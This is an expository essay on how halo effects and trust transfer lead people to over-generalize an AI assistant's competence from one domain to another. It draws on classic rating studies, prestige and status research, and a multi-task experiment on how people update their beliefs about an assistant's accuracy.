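# Halo Effects and the Spread of Trust in Capable AI Systems Across Domains

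## Halo effects, trust and warranted generalization

The halo effect is the tendency for one good impression to raise judgments of other qualities that it gives little or no information about. Psychologists first described it in how people rate one another, but it also applies to products, companies and machines. Suppose an AI assistant untangles a muddled paragraph in a user's essay and explains each correction, and the user can see that the work is good. A week later, the user asks which malaria tablets to take on a trip and whether they are safe with a blood-pressure drug, then follows the answer without checking it elsewhere. The user has no way to judge the medical advice and trusts it because the assistant did well on the essay.

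A domain is a set of tasks that require the same knowledge or skill, so correcting prose and advising on drugs are different domains. Trust transfer occurs when evidence from one domain or system changes trust in another. The term is familiar from consumer research, where Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Effects of Web-Based Groupings on Trust Transfer*, used it for cases in which beliefs about one person or organization affect beliefs about another. With a general-purpose assistant, the system being trusted stays the same and the task changes. In that situation, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users' beliefs about an assistant's accuracy did not reset when a new task began.

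Trusting an AI assistant in one domain because it has done well in another can be sensible. It becomes a problem when people trust the assistant more than the evidence warrants, and a bigger problem when they also let it make decisions for them.

### From belief to reliance to authority

Trust is a person's expectation that someone or something will do a task well, when failure could harm that person. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed decades of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, and described trust as one step in a sequence taken from social psychology. In their account, a person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to the behaviour of relying on it if circumstances allow.

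Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it. People can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. They also report that people with little confidence in their own skill rely more on the machine. A traveller who can't reach a doctor might follow the assistant's advice on medication while doubting it, and anyone who saw only the behaviour would attribute it to trust.

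Authority is the right to settle a matter, rather than only be consulted on it. Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, distinguish AI that advises and leaves the decision to a human, AI that acts unless a human overseer overrides it, and AI that acts with little or no human input. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that once an AI agent sends an email or modifies a file, the user must ask whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the output is correct. An agent's skill at writing the email is good evidence that the text is correct, but poor evidence about whether anyone should have sent it.

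Acting is different from having authority. A program that files receipts without being asked is acting, but it decides nothing important. A program that only prints recommendations has a good deal of authority if hospital rules require staff to follow them.

People may also grant authority for reasons that have little to do with trust. Lee and See cite a proposal to give automation the final say in time-critical situations, where an operator may be too slow to engage it. An employer might do the same to save money. To attribute a system's authority to a halo effect, one would therefore have to show that people formed a high opinion of the system in another domain and that this opinion led them to grant it authority.

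Validation should come before authority. It means testing a system on the tasks, people and conditions for which it will be used. For human experts, institutions do much of this validation in advance. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. The corrected essay gives the user no comparable reason to trust the system's advice on malaria tablets, because correcting an essay is a different task, and one where the user could check the result.

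### How far one success should count

Some generalizing is reasonable, because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes the positive correlation between tests of different mental abilities as one of the best-established findings in psychology. In its review of human research, *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that a single general factor accounts for about half the variance in large batteries of such tests. A manager who sees that a new colleague writes clear reports therefore has some reason to expect them to budget competently.

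How strongly a performer's skill in one ability supports expecting skill in another depends on the correlation between the two. In the simplest case, abilities A and B follow a joint normal distribution across a population of performers, with correlation r. Performers who are z standard deviations above average in A are then, on average, r times z standard deviations above average in B. *Joint Normal Distributions*, a set of teaching notes on probability, gives this rule and also the spread around that average, which is the square root of 1 − r² standard deviations.

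Say an assistant is 3 standard deviations above average at correcting essays, which puts it ahead of about 99.9% of the population. If the correlation between skill at correcting essays and skill at giving medical advice is 0.3, the best estimate is that the assistant is 0.9 standard deviations above average at medical advice, ahead of about 82%. If the correlation is 0.8, the best estimate is 2.4, ahead of about 99%. Someone who over-generalizes would estimate 3 in both cases.

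| Correlation between A and B | Expected standing in B when A is 3 | Over-generalizer's estimate | Overshoot | Chance of being below average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 | about 1 in 30,000 |

Generalization is warranted when trust in B rises no more than the real correlation justifies. The justified rise is at most 0.9 in the first row and 2.4 in the second. Refusing to generalize at all is not a safe default either, because a user who ignores the essay predicts average performance in B, which is too low by 0.9 or 2.4. This user's error is smaller than the over-generalizer's when the correlation is below 0.5 and larger when it is above 0.5.

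The shrinkage is easy to underrate even when the abilities are clearly related. *Joint Normal Distributions* includes an exercise in which students' reading scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, average 610 with a standard deviation of 70. Their mathematics scores average 640 with a standard deviation of 80, and the correlation between the two is 0.7. For a student who scores 700 in reading, the formula gives an expected mathematics score of 712. If the student were as many standard deviations above average in mathematics as in reading, the score would be 743.

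The benchmark shows how a performer compares with a population, but only validation can show whether the performer is good enough. This limit matters a good deal for medical advice, because if the average assistant gives dangerous advice about drug interactions, one that is 0.9 standard deviations better may be dangerous too.

Most people have learned which abilities go together by watching other people, so their estimate of r may not hold for machines. Someone who writes well has usually had years of schooling, which taught them other things too. A pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic and cannot spell, but this misleads nobody because it gives no answers about spelling. A language model, however, produces fluent prose on every subject, whether or not it has the knowledge that such prose usually indicates in a person. The correlation for machines could be lower or higher than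 the one for people. Two earlier studies cited in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of .56 and .73 between models' benchmark results, while *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found college mathematics much less closely tied to general ability than most subjects.

People seem to use r badly even when they have a rough idea of its value. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave three groups of 32 to 37 people the same ten percentile scores and asked them to predict students' grade averages. They told one group that the scores were the students' percentile ranks on grades, so the group only had to convert ranks into averages. They told another that the scores came from a test of mental concentration on which the same person could get quite different results from day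 to day. They told the third that the scores measured sense of humour, and that humour could not predict grades with high accuracy.

Predictions from the unreliable concentration test were as extreme as the translations. Predictions from sense of humour were closer to the average, but only by as much as a correlation of about .70 would warrant. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people fail to move their predictions towards the average when they see the evidence and the outcome as signs of the same trait. Their explanation fits the case of the essay and the malaria tablets rather well, if the user takes both as signs of the assistant's intelligence.

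Knowing the true correlation may not help much. The same paper describes experienced Israeli army assessors who predicted the final grades of officer candidates in over 200 cases. They knew well that such predictions correlated with results at only about .20 to .40. But apart from predicting too few failures, they spread their forecasts as widely as the actual grades, as if they could foresee them perfectly.

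These were judgments about students and soldiers, and the participants in the experiments got no feedback on their predictions. Users of an assistant get some, at least where its mistakes show, but feedback from one domain can also mislead them. Kahneman and Tversky point out that consistent evidence makes people more confident, even though closely correlated pieces of evidence predict less well together than independent ones of the same quality. A user who has watched the assistant correct an essay, a cover letter and a complaint to the landlord may feel that it has proved itself three times, but the three successes are little better evidence than one of how well it handles drug interactions.

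### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The benchmark concerns what a person should expect of a performer. Lee and See provide terms for comparing what people actually expect with what a machine can do.

Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a system and how reliable it is. If an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a user who expects 95 correct answers overtrusts it, and one who expects 40 distrusts it. Lee and See argue that overtrust leads to misuse, where people rely on a machine for work it can't do well, and distrust leads to disuse, where people reject a machine that would have helped.

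Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of ability. If one assistant is right 60% of the time and another 90%, a user who estimates 74% and 76% is exactly right on average. But the 30-point gap in ability has become a 2-point gap in trust, which is little help in choosing between them.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system. Suppose an assistant is right about grammar 95% of the time and about drug interactions 60% of the time. A user whose trust has high functional specificity expects different accuracy on the two subjects, while a user whose trust has low functional specificity might expect 90% accuracy from the assistant as a whole. A halo effect across domains is a failure of functional specificity. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, in which trust follows changes in a machine's ability from moment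 to moment. Without it, people can keep relying on a machine after it fails. In one of their examples of misplaced reliance, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Their review also suggests how trust spreads from one function to another. People base trust on a machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for, and they infer one of these from another. A user who sees an assistant correct an essay well may infer that it understands what it reads, and then expect it to be good with medical leaflets too. Both inferences are plausible, but the first is weaker because the user has seen only the assistant's performance, not its process.

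People can trust more selectively than this might suggest. In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See conclude that how selective trust is depends on operators' goals and the information they get. Separate controllers are fairly easy to judge separately. A chat assistant answers every kind of question in the same window and voice, which probably makes it harder to judge its reliability on each kind separately.

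People don't assume that a machine good at one thing is good at everything. Baines and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred an AI adviser for sums and a human adviser for naming the emotion on a face in a photograph. They chose according to their beliefs about what machines do well. Such beliefs can limit a halo effect, but they can also be out of date.

### What counts as evidence

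Much of the research on trust transfer asks participants to watch a system do one task and rate how well they think it will do another. Ratings are the most direct way to measure belief, and they can detect small changes. But they have no consequences for the participant, and someone who rates an assistant 6 out of 7 for medical knowledge may still call a doctor instead of relying on the assistant.

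Choices are a closer measure of reliance. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists compliance with a system's recommendations, decision time and delegation among the behavioural measures researchers use. Experimenters can also attach money to the decision, so that misplaced trust costs participants money. But choices depend on convenience, workload and self-confidence as well as trust, and laboratory experiments seldom reproduce the stakes of a medical decision.

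Market behaviour shows what people do with their own money over months or years, for example when customers who like a firm's existing products buy its first product in a new category. Price, advertising and shelf space also affect these purchases, so sales figures alone seldom isolate the effect of reputation.

Institutional decisions bear most directly on authority, as when a regulator clears a device because it resembles one already on the market, or a hospital signs a contract for a system that built its reputation in another domain. These decisions often leave written records, which may show whether anyone asked for validation in the new domain. But they are few, and the people who made them had to consider budgets, competitors and deadlines as well as the system's record.

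## Halo effects in judging people and choosing advisers

The best-known early figures on the halo effect come from ratings that US Army officers gave their men during the First World War. The officers scored physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character, and in 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined whether they had judged each one separately. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook on selecting and rating staff, gives his results for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .64 with his ratings of character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique.

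Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". They looked too high because a cadet's build should have little to do with his intelligence, and too even because real abilities go together to very different degrees. Intelligence, for example, should go with leadership far more than with physique. Three other raters produced lower correlations, averaging .31 for physique with intelligence, .39 for physique with leadership and .28 for physique with character, but he distrusted those too. Ratings by eight judges gave an average correlation of .67 between a cadet's general ability as an officer and his ability to fly, a narrow skill. Thorndike thought raters decided whether a man was good or poor overall, then marked each quality to match. Others had noticed the pattern before him, as Saal (1980) recounts, but Thorndike named it.

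### True and illusory halo

His figures come from forms that officers filled in, and the cadets' real abilities may account for part of them. An officer in an air service is more useful if he flies well, so some of the .67 surely reflected a real correlation. In 1981 the psychologist William Cooper distinguished true halo, the real correlation between traits, from illusory halo, which is whatever the rater adds to it, for instance by filling gaps in what they have seen with a general impression.

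Ratings alone can't separate halo from a real correlation between traits, as a small model shows. Suppose each rating is the sum of a person's true standing on a trait and the rater's liking for that person, and liking is unrelated to either trait. If the true standings have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and liking adds a variance of h to both ratings, then the ratings correlate at (ρ + h) / (1 + h). If the traits correlate at .51, the ratings of a judge with no halo (h = 0) will also correlate at .51. A judge whose liking adds a variance of 0.84 will produce the same correlation when the traits correlate at only .10, even though liking accounts for nearly half the variation in that judge's ratings.

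A low correlation doesn't show that a rater is unbiased either. Careless marking adds random noise, which increases the denominator of the correlation but leaves the numerator unchanged, so a rater who is both biased and careless can still produce a modest correlation.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, describe another way that liking people can correlate with rating their looks highly without a halo effect. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student may like witty men and admire lean, ascetic looks. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both will rate the men they like as good-looking, even though neither judgment influenced the other.

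Employers used low correlations between ratings of different traits as a sign of good ratings. *Procedures in employment psychology* lists the absence of halo among its criteria for comparing rating methods. By that standard, a form that lowers the correlation between ratings of two traits looks like an improvement, even if the traits are correlated and the new ratings are less accurate. In 1993 Murphy, Jako and Anhalt reviewed this research and concluded that the main elements of the usual conception of halo were wrong or problematic. They recommended that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because nobody had separated true halo from illusory halo and the consequences of halo errors were often unclear.

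Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, raises a broader objection to research on social judgment. An error in the laboratory is a departure from some model of how people should judge the material they are given, and it need not be a mistake outside the laboratory. Someone who expects well-liked colleagues to be competent may be right fairly often, if competence is part of why those colleagues are liked.

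Experiments can avoid the measurement problem. If a researcher keeps a person's looks or work the same and changes only the general impression, any difference in the ratings must come from the impression. A researcher can also invent performers whose qualities are unrelated to one another, so that any correlation in the ratings comes from the raters. Comparing ratings with test scores helps too, though good tests of character are scarce.

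### One lecturer in two moods

Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students at the University of Michigan one of two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. Half the students saw a warm version, in which he said he enjoyed class discussion and set papers that students seemed to like. The other half saw a cold version, in which he said he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

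The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Liking averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, while the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

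He might have smiled more when he was playing the warm teacher, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. This is good evidence that his words changed how he looked to students, although the group was small. A silent film can't rule out a change in his accent, so the finding about the accent is less secure.

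When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original students whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether the instructor's looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said these traits had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of the traits. Most students kept to their denials when questioned further. One said she had judged his appearance before he began talking and then "stuck with it".

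Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's assurances that they can judge independently deserve suspicion, even when they are honest, and applied this to blind review and conflict-of-interest rules. The same caution applies to surveys that ask users whether an assistant's success at one task has affected how they judge its other answers.

The experiment also settled whether a halo effect can make people misjudge qualities they can observe for themselves, which earlier work had left open. Nisbett and Wilson call this the strong version of the effect, and distinguish it from a weak version in which people guess at qualities they know little about. Someone judging a stranger's personality from an attractive photograph can show only the weak version, because they have nothing else to go on. The students in this experiment, however, had seen the instructor's face and heard his voice.

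Both versions could affect how people treat an AI assistant's advice. The weak version would lead a traveller who can't judge advice on malaria tablets to trust it because the assistant corrected an essay well. The strong version would lead a pharmacist who could check the advice to read it less critically than the same advice from an unfamiliar program.

Other experiments suggest that the strong version of the halo effect extends beyond the study with the Belgian. *She just doesn't look like a philosopher* (Forgas, 2011) describes a 1968 experiment in which students judged the same guest lecturer to be taller when the experimenter introduced him as a high-status academic. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who believed that a lecturer was warm judged him to be a more effective teacher than students who believed he was cold. That finding is more relevant to choosing an adviser, since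 it shows perceived warmth influencing judgments of competence.

The weak version has held up in a much larger sample. Gulati and colleagues had 2,748 participants rate photographs of faces, some altered with a beauty filter. Participants rated the same people as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy with the filter than without it.

### Whether good or bad impressions spread further

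Nisbett and Wilson had no neutral version of the interview, so we can't tell from their results whether warmth raised the ratings or coldness lowered them. An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, on attractiveness, included a neutral condition. They asked 60 male students to mark either a well-written or a poorly written essay. A third of the students saw a photograph of an attractive woman they believed was the author, a third saw one of an unattractive woman, and a third saw no photograph. The table gives their average marks out of 9.

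| | Attractive author | No photograph | Unattractive author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written essay | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Poorly written essay | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Compared with scores for essays without a photograph, attractiveness raised the good essay's score by 0.1 and the poor essay's by 0.5, while unattractiveness lowered them by 0.7 and 2.0. In this case, the bad impression had a larger effect than the good one, especially for the poor essay.

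In 2016 Gräf and Unkelbach found the opposite pattern when people inferred one trait from another. Good behaviour led people to expect unrelated good traits more than bad behaviour led them to expect unrelated bad ones. In their example, honesty makes a person seem industrious, but lying doesn't make a person seem lazy. Their explanation is that good qualities resemble one another more than bad qualities do, so one fault is weaker evidence of another.

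The two results don't necessarily conflict. Landy and Sigall's students decided how harshly to mark a piece of work in front of them, while Gräf and Unkelbach's participants guessed at traits they had not seen. Judging an assistant's medical advice from its editing is much closer to the second task, so Gräf and Unkelbach's finding gives some reason to expect that an assistant's successes will affect trust in its other abilities more than its failures will. Distrust spreading from one AI system to another is a separate case.

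Good and bad impressions spread to some qualities but not others. In 1972, Dion, Berscheid and Walster showed 60 students photographs of more and less attractive people. The students expected the attractive people to have better characters, better jobs and happier marriages, but also to be worse parents. A favourable impression evidently spreads according to people's beliefs about which qualities go together.

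### Choosing whom to ask

Ratings of a lecturer's accent have no consequences for the student. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a halo also affects which adviser people choose when they have evidence about who is good at the task.

Their American participants worked online and alternated between two tasks. In one, they saw a coloured shape and guessed whether it was a "blap", a made-up category. The experimenters had assigned the answers at random, so there was no rule to discover, and participants were right about half the time. In the other, they agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as the claim that lowering the voting age would interest young people in politics.

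After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four "sources", which they believed were earlier participants but were actually algorithms. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, so political agreement was unrelated to skill. Participants saw each source respond to 20 shapes and 20 statements, and learned after every shape whether the source had been right.

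Participants then rated each source's competence with shapes on a scale from 0 to 100. They next classified 120 new shapes, choosing for each one which of two sources to hear from. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source | Competence rating, experiment 1 | Share of choices, experiment 1 | Competence rating, experiment 2 | Share of choices, experiment 2 |
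|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% correct | 75 | 33% | 72 | 33% |
| Like-minded, 50% correct | 69 | 30% | 67 | 27% |
| Opposed, 80% correct | 63 | 24% | 62 | 23% |
| Opposed, 50% correct | 56 | 13% | 58 | 18% |

Political agreement moved competence ratings by 9 to 13 points, while real skill moved them by only 4 to 7. In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded source who was guessing above the opposed source who was usually right. They also chose the like-minded guesser more often, but that difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment (p = .038, against .11 in the second). The evidence that political agreement distorts judgments of competence is therefore stronger than the evidence that people choose a like-minded guesser over a skilled opponent.

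The shares of choices imply that participants received less accurate advice than they could have. Each of the six possible pairs of sources came up equally often, and five of them included at least one accurate source. If the sources stayed as accurate as before, someone who always picked the better source would have received correct advice 75% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would have given 65%, and the choices in the first experiment gave about 67%. Participants therefore achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over a coin toss.

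Participants lowered their scores more by ignoring good advice. When an accurate source disagreed with them in the first experiment, they kept their own answer about four times in ten, which probably brought their score down to around 60%. They expected a bonus of between $2.50 and $7.50 depending on performance, but everyone who completed the experiment got $5 regardless of their score.

The halo affected whom participants asked for advice more than whose advice they followed. In the second experiment, they changed their answer in 52% of disagreements with the accurate source that had opposing political views, and in 45% of disagreements with the like-minded source that was guessing. The effect on whom they asked is still a problem, because people can't learn from an adviser they never consult.

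Beliefs about an adviser's competence may not fully explain why people rely on that adviser. In a statistical model of the experiment, competence ratings accounted for about 40% of the effect of politics on whom participants chose to hear from. Participants may also have liked hearing from people who agreed with them, however skilled they thought those people were. But the ratings accounted for nearly all of the effect of politics on whether participants changed their answers. Marks and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not manipulate them, so the percentages are only a rough guide to causation.

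The sample probably makes the halo look stronger than it is in the general population. Before the ratings, participants took a test on which sources were more similar to them, and only those who got at least 11 of 12 questions right went on to choose advisers. That removed 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. Everyone who remained had noticed the sources' politics, and the test had just reminded them of it. They took no equivalent test on which sources were good at shapes.

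People may also have a sensible reason to prefer their own side. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people infer that members of their own party are better placed to know the facts, and that this inference can serve a sincere wish to be right. Such an inference could explain a starting preference in the shape task, but it would have to be very strong to survive the evidence. An accurate source got about 16 of its 20 shapes right and a guesser about 10. For someone who knows that every source is either 80% or 50% accurate, each right answer in place of a wrong one multiplies the odds that the source is accurate by four, so six multiply them by 4,096. Few people trust their party's judgment of shapes strongly enough to outweigh that. But participants had to keep track of four records at once, with political statements in between, and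 an imperfect memory of the scores would leave more room for the starting preference.

A preference for one's own side also appears with more familiar material. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, paid participants to judge the accuracy of nonpolitical news headlines. Accurate information swayed Democrats less when it came from Republicans than when it came from other Democrats.

In both experiments the halo came from shared politics. Trust in a capable AI system would have to spread from proven skill, and Marks and colleagues have only a little evidence on that. Overall, participants did not see sources who were good at the shape task as more similar to themselves. Among politically like-minded sources, they saw the accurate one as slightly more similar than the guesser (81 against 77 in the first experiment), but skill did not make political opponents seem more similar.

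### Prestige inside and outside its domain

Research on prestige deals more directly with skill. In the study of cultural evolution, a person has prestige when others freely copy, watch or defer to them, usually because they have been successful at something. Copying such people saves learners from having to find out who is really good. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that prestige can stay within a domain, so that someone who doesn't play hockey has no reason to defer to a good hockey player. But they also thought prestigious people have influence beyond their domain, partly because some skills transfer and partly because it is hard to tell which of a successful person's habits made them successful.

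Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this with 397 people, who took a 100-question online quiz in groups of about ten. The questions covered geography, art history, languages and estimating weights. Participants could answer each question themselves or copy another group member's answer, which scored a point if it was right. In the first 60 questions, they could see how well each person had scored on the current topic. In the last 40, they could see only how often others had copied each person, and had to choose which version of that information to look at.

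When choosing between information on how often others had copied a person on the current topic and how often across all topics, participants overwhelmingly chose the current topic. They also overwhelmingly chose information on all topics over information on one different topic. When the only alternative was a random identification number, they preferred information on the different topic.

This order is sensible because skill carries over only partly between topics. In an earlier experiment with the same quiz, *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) found that scores in the two rounds correlated at .55 to .78 within a topic and at .24 to .60 between different topics. Someone who is good at geography is therefore likely to be somewhat better than average at art history, so a modest amount of trust transfer is warranted by the correlation benchmark. Participants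 weren't told about these correlations and got no feedback on their answers. They used prestige only when it had some connection with success and they couldn't see the scores directly.

These participants look much more discriminating than those who classified shapes, probably in good part because the information reached them differently. The quiz gave them a count labelled by topic, whereas people judging the shape sources had to piece together a record from memory. The quiz participants also had no political reason to like or dislike anyone. And the quiz measured which information people preferred to look at, not how far they trusted it. Someone who copies a geography expert on a question about art, because the alternative is a random number, may have little confidence in the answer.

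Other research on prestige is mixed. Brand and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged three and four copied an adult's choice of object if bystanders had paid attention to that adult during a task with objects, but not during a task with food. Jiménez and Mesoudi found no effect of prestige on how readily people pass on novel, controversial arguments, whether the arguments were inside or outside the source's field. Fame gets athletes an audience for their medical and political advice whether or not anyone believes them.

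Brand and colleagues suggest that how people use prestige depends on what they have learned about how domains are related. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* fits this view, arguing that biases in whom people copy are either innate and general, or learned from one's culture and specific to a domain. If so, people should be most discriminating where they have long experience of who is good at what. They have had centuries to learn that a good boat-builder may know nothing about medicine, but only a few years to learn that a language model that is good at one task may be bad at another.

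### Status and the burden of proof

Prestige is also linked to holding a formal position. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) studied groups such as chess and kayaking clubs in Cornwall, whose members completed a quiz together. Members' prestige was unrelated to how well they did in the quiz but was related to whether they held a post such as captain, teacher or secretary. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, the men whom villagers named as important likewise knew no more than others about medicinal plants but were more likely to hold formal positions.

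From the 1960s onwards, the sociologists Joseph Berger, Bernard Cohen and Morris Zelditch developed a theory of how such standing turns into influence over a new task in groups whose members must solve a problem together. They called the process status generalization. The characteristics that give people status can be specific, such as skill at mathematics, or diffuse, such as occupation, education or sex. Diffuse characteristics carry vague expectations of general ability.

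According to the theory, members of a group notice a characteristic if it sets them apart from one another or bears on the task. They then treat it as relevant unless something shows that it isn't. Berger and his colleagues called this the burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants to stop status from carrying over. Members combine the characteristics they have noticed into an expectation of how well each person will do, giving more weight to those more closely connected to the task. People who are expected to do better get more chances to speak, have their contributions rated more highly, and prevail more often when the group disagrees.

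In an early test, James Moore told women at a junior college that their unseen partner in a visual judgment task came either from a high school or from Stanford University. The women deferred more often to a partner they thought was from Stanford, although attending a university does little to qualify someone to compare black and white patterns.

Status generalization differs from the halo that Nisbett and Wilson produced because it doesn't require anyone to like the high-status person. It is also closer to authority, because it concerns whose answer the group adopts. But it has limits. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, the experimenters told some students that the lecturer was a professor of social psychology and others that he was a professor of physical education, and this made no difference to how the students saw him. Perhaps they did not regard one discipline as higher in status than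 the other. They were also judging a lecturer rather than solving a problem together, so the experiment falls outside the conditions for which Berger and his colleagues designed the theory.

Where people place the burden of proof may also explain the results of the experiment with shapes. Participants had direct evidence of each source's skill, but nobody told them that political agreement had no bearing on it. If people add relevant evidence to what they have already noticed, and drop a characteristic only when something rules it out, then both politics and accuracy should affect the ratings, as they did. Telling participants at the outset that politics and skill with shapes are unrelated would test this explanation. If it applies to choosing advisers, the 9 to 13 points that came from political agreement should largely disappear.

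## How trust carries over when one machine changes task

In the experiment with coloured shapes, participants chose among several advisers. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju instead kept the adviser the same and changed the task. They gave 240 American adults one simulated assistant and three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about photographs.

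Each task had ten questions, for a total of 7,200 across all participants. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% on the photographs. The grammar questions had only two possible answers, so 30% was worse than chance. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

Before each task, participants gave their prior belief by rating from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. For each question, they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer alongside the assistant's and gave a new estimate. Their last estimate in a task was the posterior belief that they could carry into the next one. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

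The main regression predicts the prior in a new task from the posterior in the task before:

prior in new task = constant + β × posterior from last task + adjustments for the task and its position

A β of 0 means participants started each task afresh, and a β of 1 means they carried the whole difference in their beliefs from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues estimated β at 0.30 in their main model and 0.43 in a simpler one, so a participant who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than someone else's started the next about 3 to 4 points higher.

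Participants also seem to have had little idea which task would suit the assistant. Its real accuracy differed by up to 60 points between tasks, but after adjustment for the previous posterior, participants' average priors for the three tasks were within 3 points of one another, a gap that could easily be chance.

### Whether people should start afresh

Biswas and colleagues treat β = 0 as rational because the tasks are unrelated. But a user who thinks that AI systems good at one task tend to be good at others should carry some trust over. By the correlation benchmark, a β of 0.30 is right for a user who believes that ability at the two tasks correlates at 0.30 and varies equally widely in both. Earlier studies found higher average correlations between language models' benchmark results, which would justify a higher β.

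In this experiment, carrying beliefs over from one task to the next misled participants. After the 90% task, the next task was at either 30% or 60%, an average of 45%, while after the 30% task the average was 75%. Participants couldn't have known this, so the error isn't evidence that they reasoned badly.

### Carryover or general optimism

The regression may also overstate how much trust people carried over from one task to the next. Suppose an optimist always expects 80% accuracy from an AI system and a sceptic always expects 50%. Neither uses one task to judge the next, yet their posteriors on the first task perfectly predict their priors on the second.

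The participants did differ in this way. Each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation went with a prior 8.4 points higher. The main model gives each participant a personal baseline, but this removes only part of such differences. Biswas and colleagues found that β stayed the same when they adjusted for AI literacy and enjoyment of hard thinking, but they did not adjust for general trust in automation, the trait most likely to matter.

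Several regressions in their appendix help separate carryover from optimism. The table converts each result to the change in the next prior associated with a 10-point difference in the predictor.

| Predictor from the previous task | Change in next prior |
|---|---|
| Posterior belief, simple regression | 4.3 points |
| Posterior belief, with partial adjustment for personal baselines | 3.0 points |
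| Posterior belief, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| Assistant's actual accuracy, with posterior belief also in the regression | 0.2 points (not significant) |
| Assistant's actual accuracy, without posterior belief | 0.9 points |

The third row removes stable optimism completely, and its estimate of carryover is close to zero. That estimate is probably too low, because each person changed tasks only twice, so it should not be taken alone as evidence that the headline result is nearly all optimism. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high prior will tend to finish it with a high posterior too. Their posterior has then risen since the first task, but their prior is likely to fall back in the third, which hides real carryover.

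Accuracy barely predicts the next prior in the fourth row (a coefficient of 0.018), where the regression also includes reported belief, but predicts it clearly in the last row (0.088), where belief is left out. Biswas and colleagues describe the fourth row as the result of replacing reported belief with actual accuracy, but their table shows that the regression included both. Watching the assistant do well raises a participant's belief, which raises the next prior, so accuracy has little left to explain once belief is included. The last row is the best evidence that participants carried anything over between tasks, because the order of tasks was random and optimists were therefore no more likely than sceptics to have just seen an accurate assistant.

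The effect is modest. Raising the assistant's accuracy from 30% to 90% in one task raised the prior for the next task by about 5 points. Two of the other regressions together imply that the same change raised posterior belief by roughly 30 points. By this rough calculation, a 10-point rise in posterior belief would raise the next prior by a little over 1.5 points, about half of the 3 points in the main model. Stable optimism would account for the other half. The calculation may understate carryover, because by the third task everyone had seen the assistant at both of the other accuracy levels and only the order differed.

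### Slow learning and the decision to rely

How long an imported belief lasts depends on how fast people learn from the new task. Biswas and colleagues compared participants with a Bayesian rule, which treats a prior as an imaginary record of past answers. If someone's belief of 70% is as firm as if they had already seen 10 answers, 7 of them right, then one wrong answer should lower it to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. In general, the change after answer number t should be

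(outcome − belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, belief is the rule's own estimate just before that answer, and n is the size of the imaginary record. To estimate n, the researchers asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

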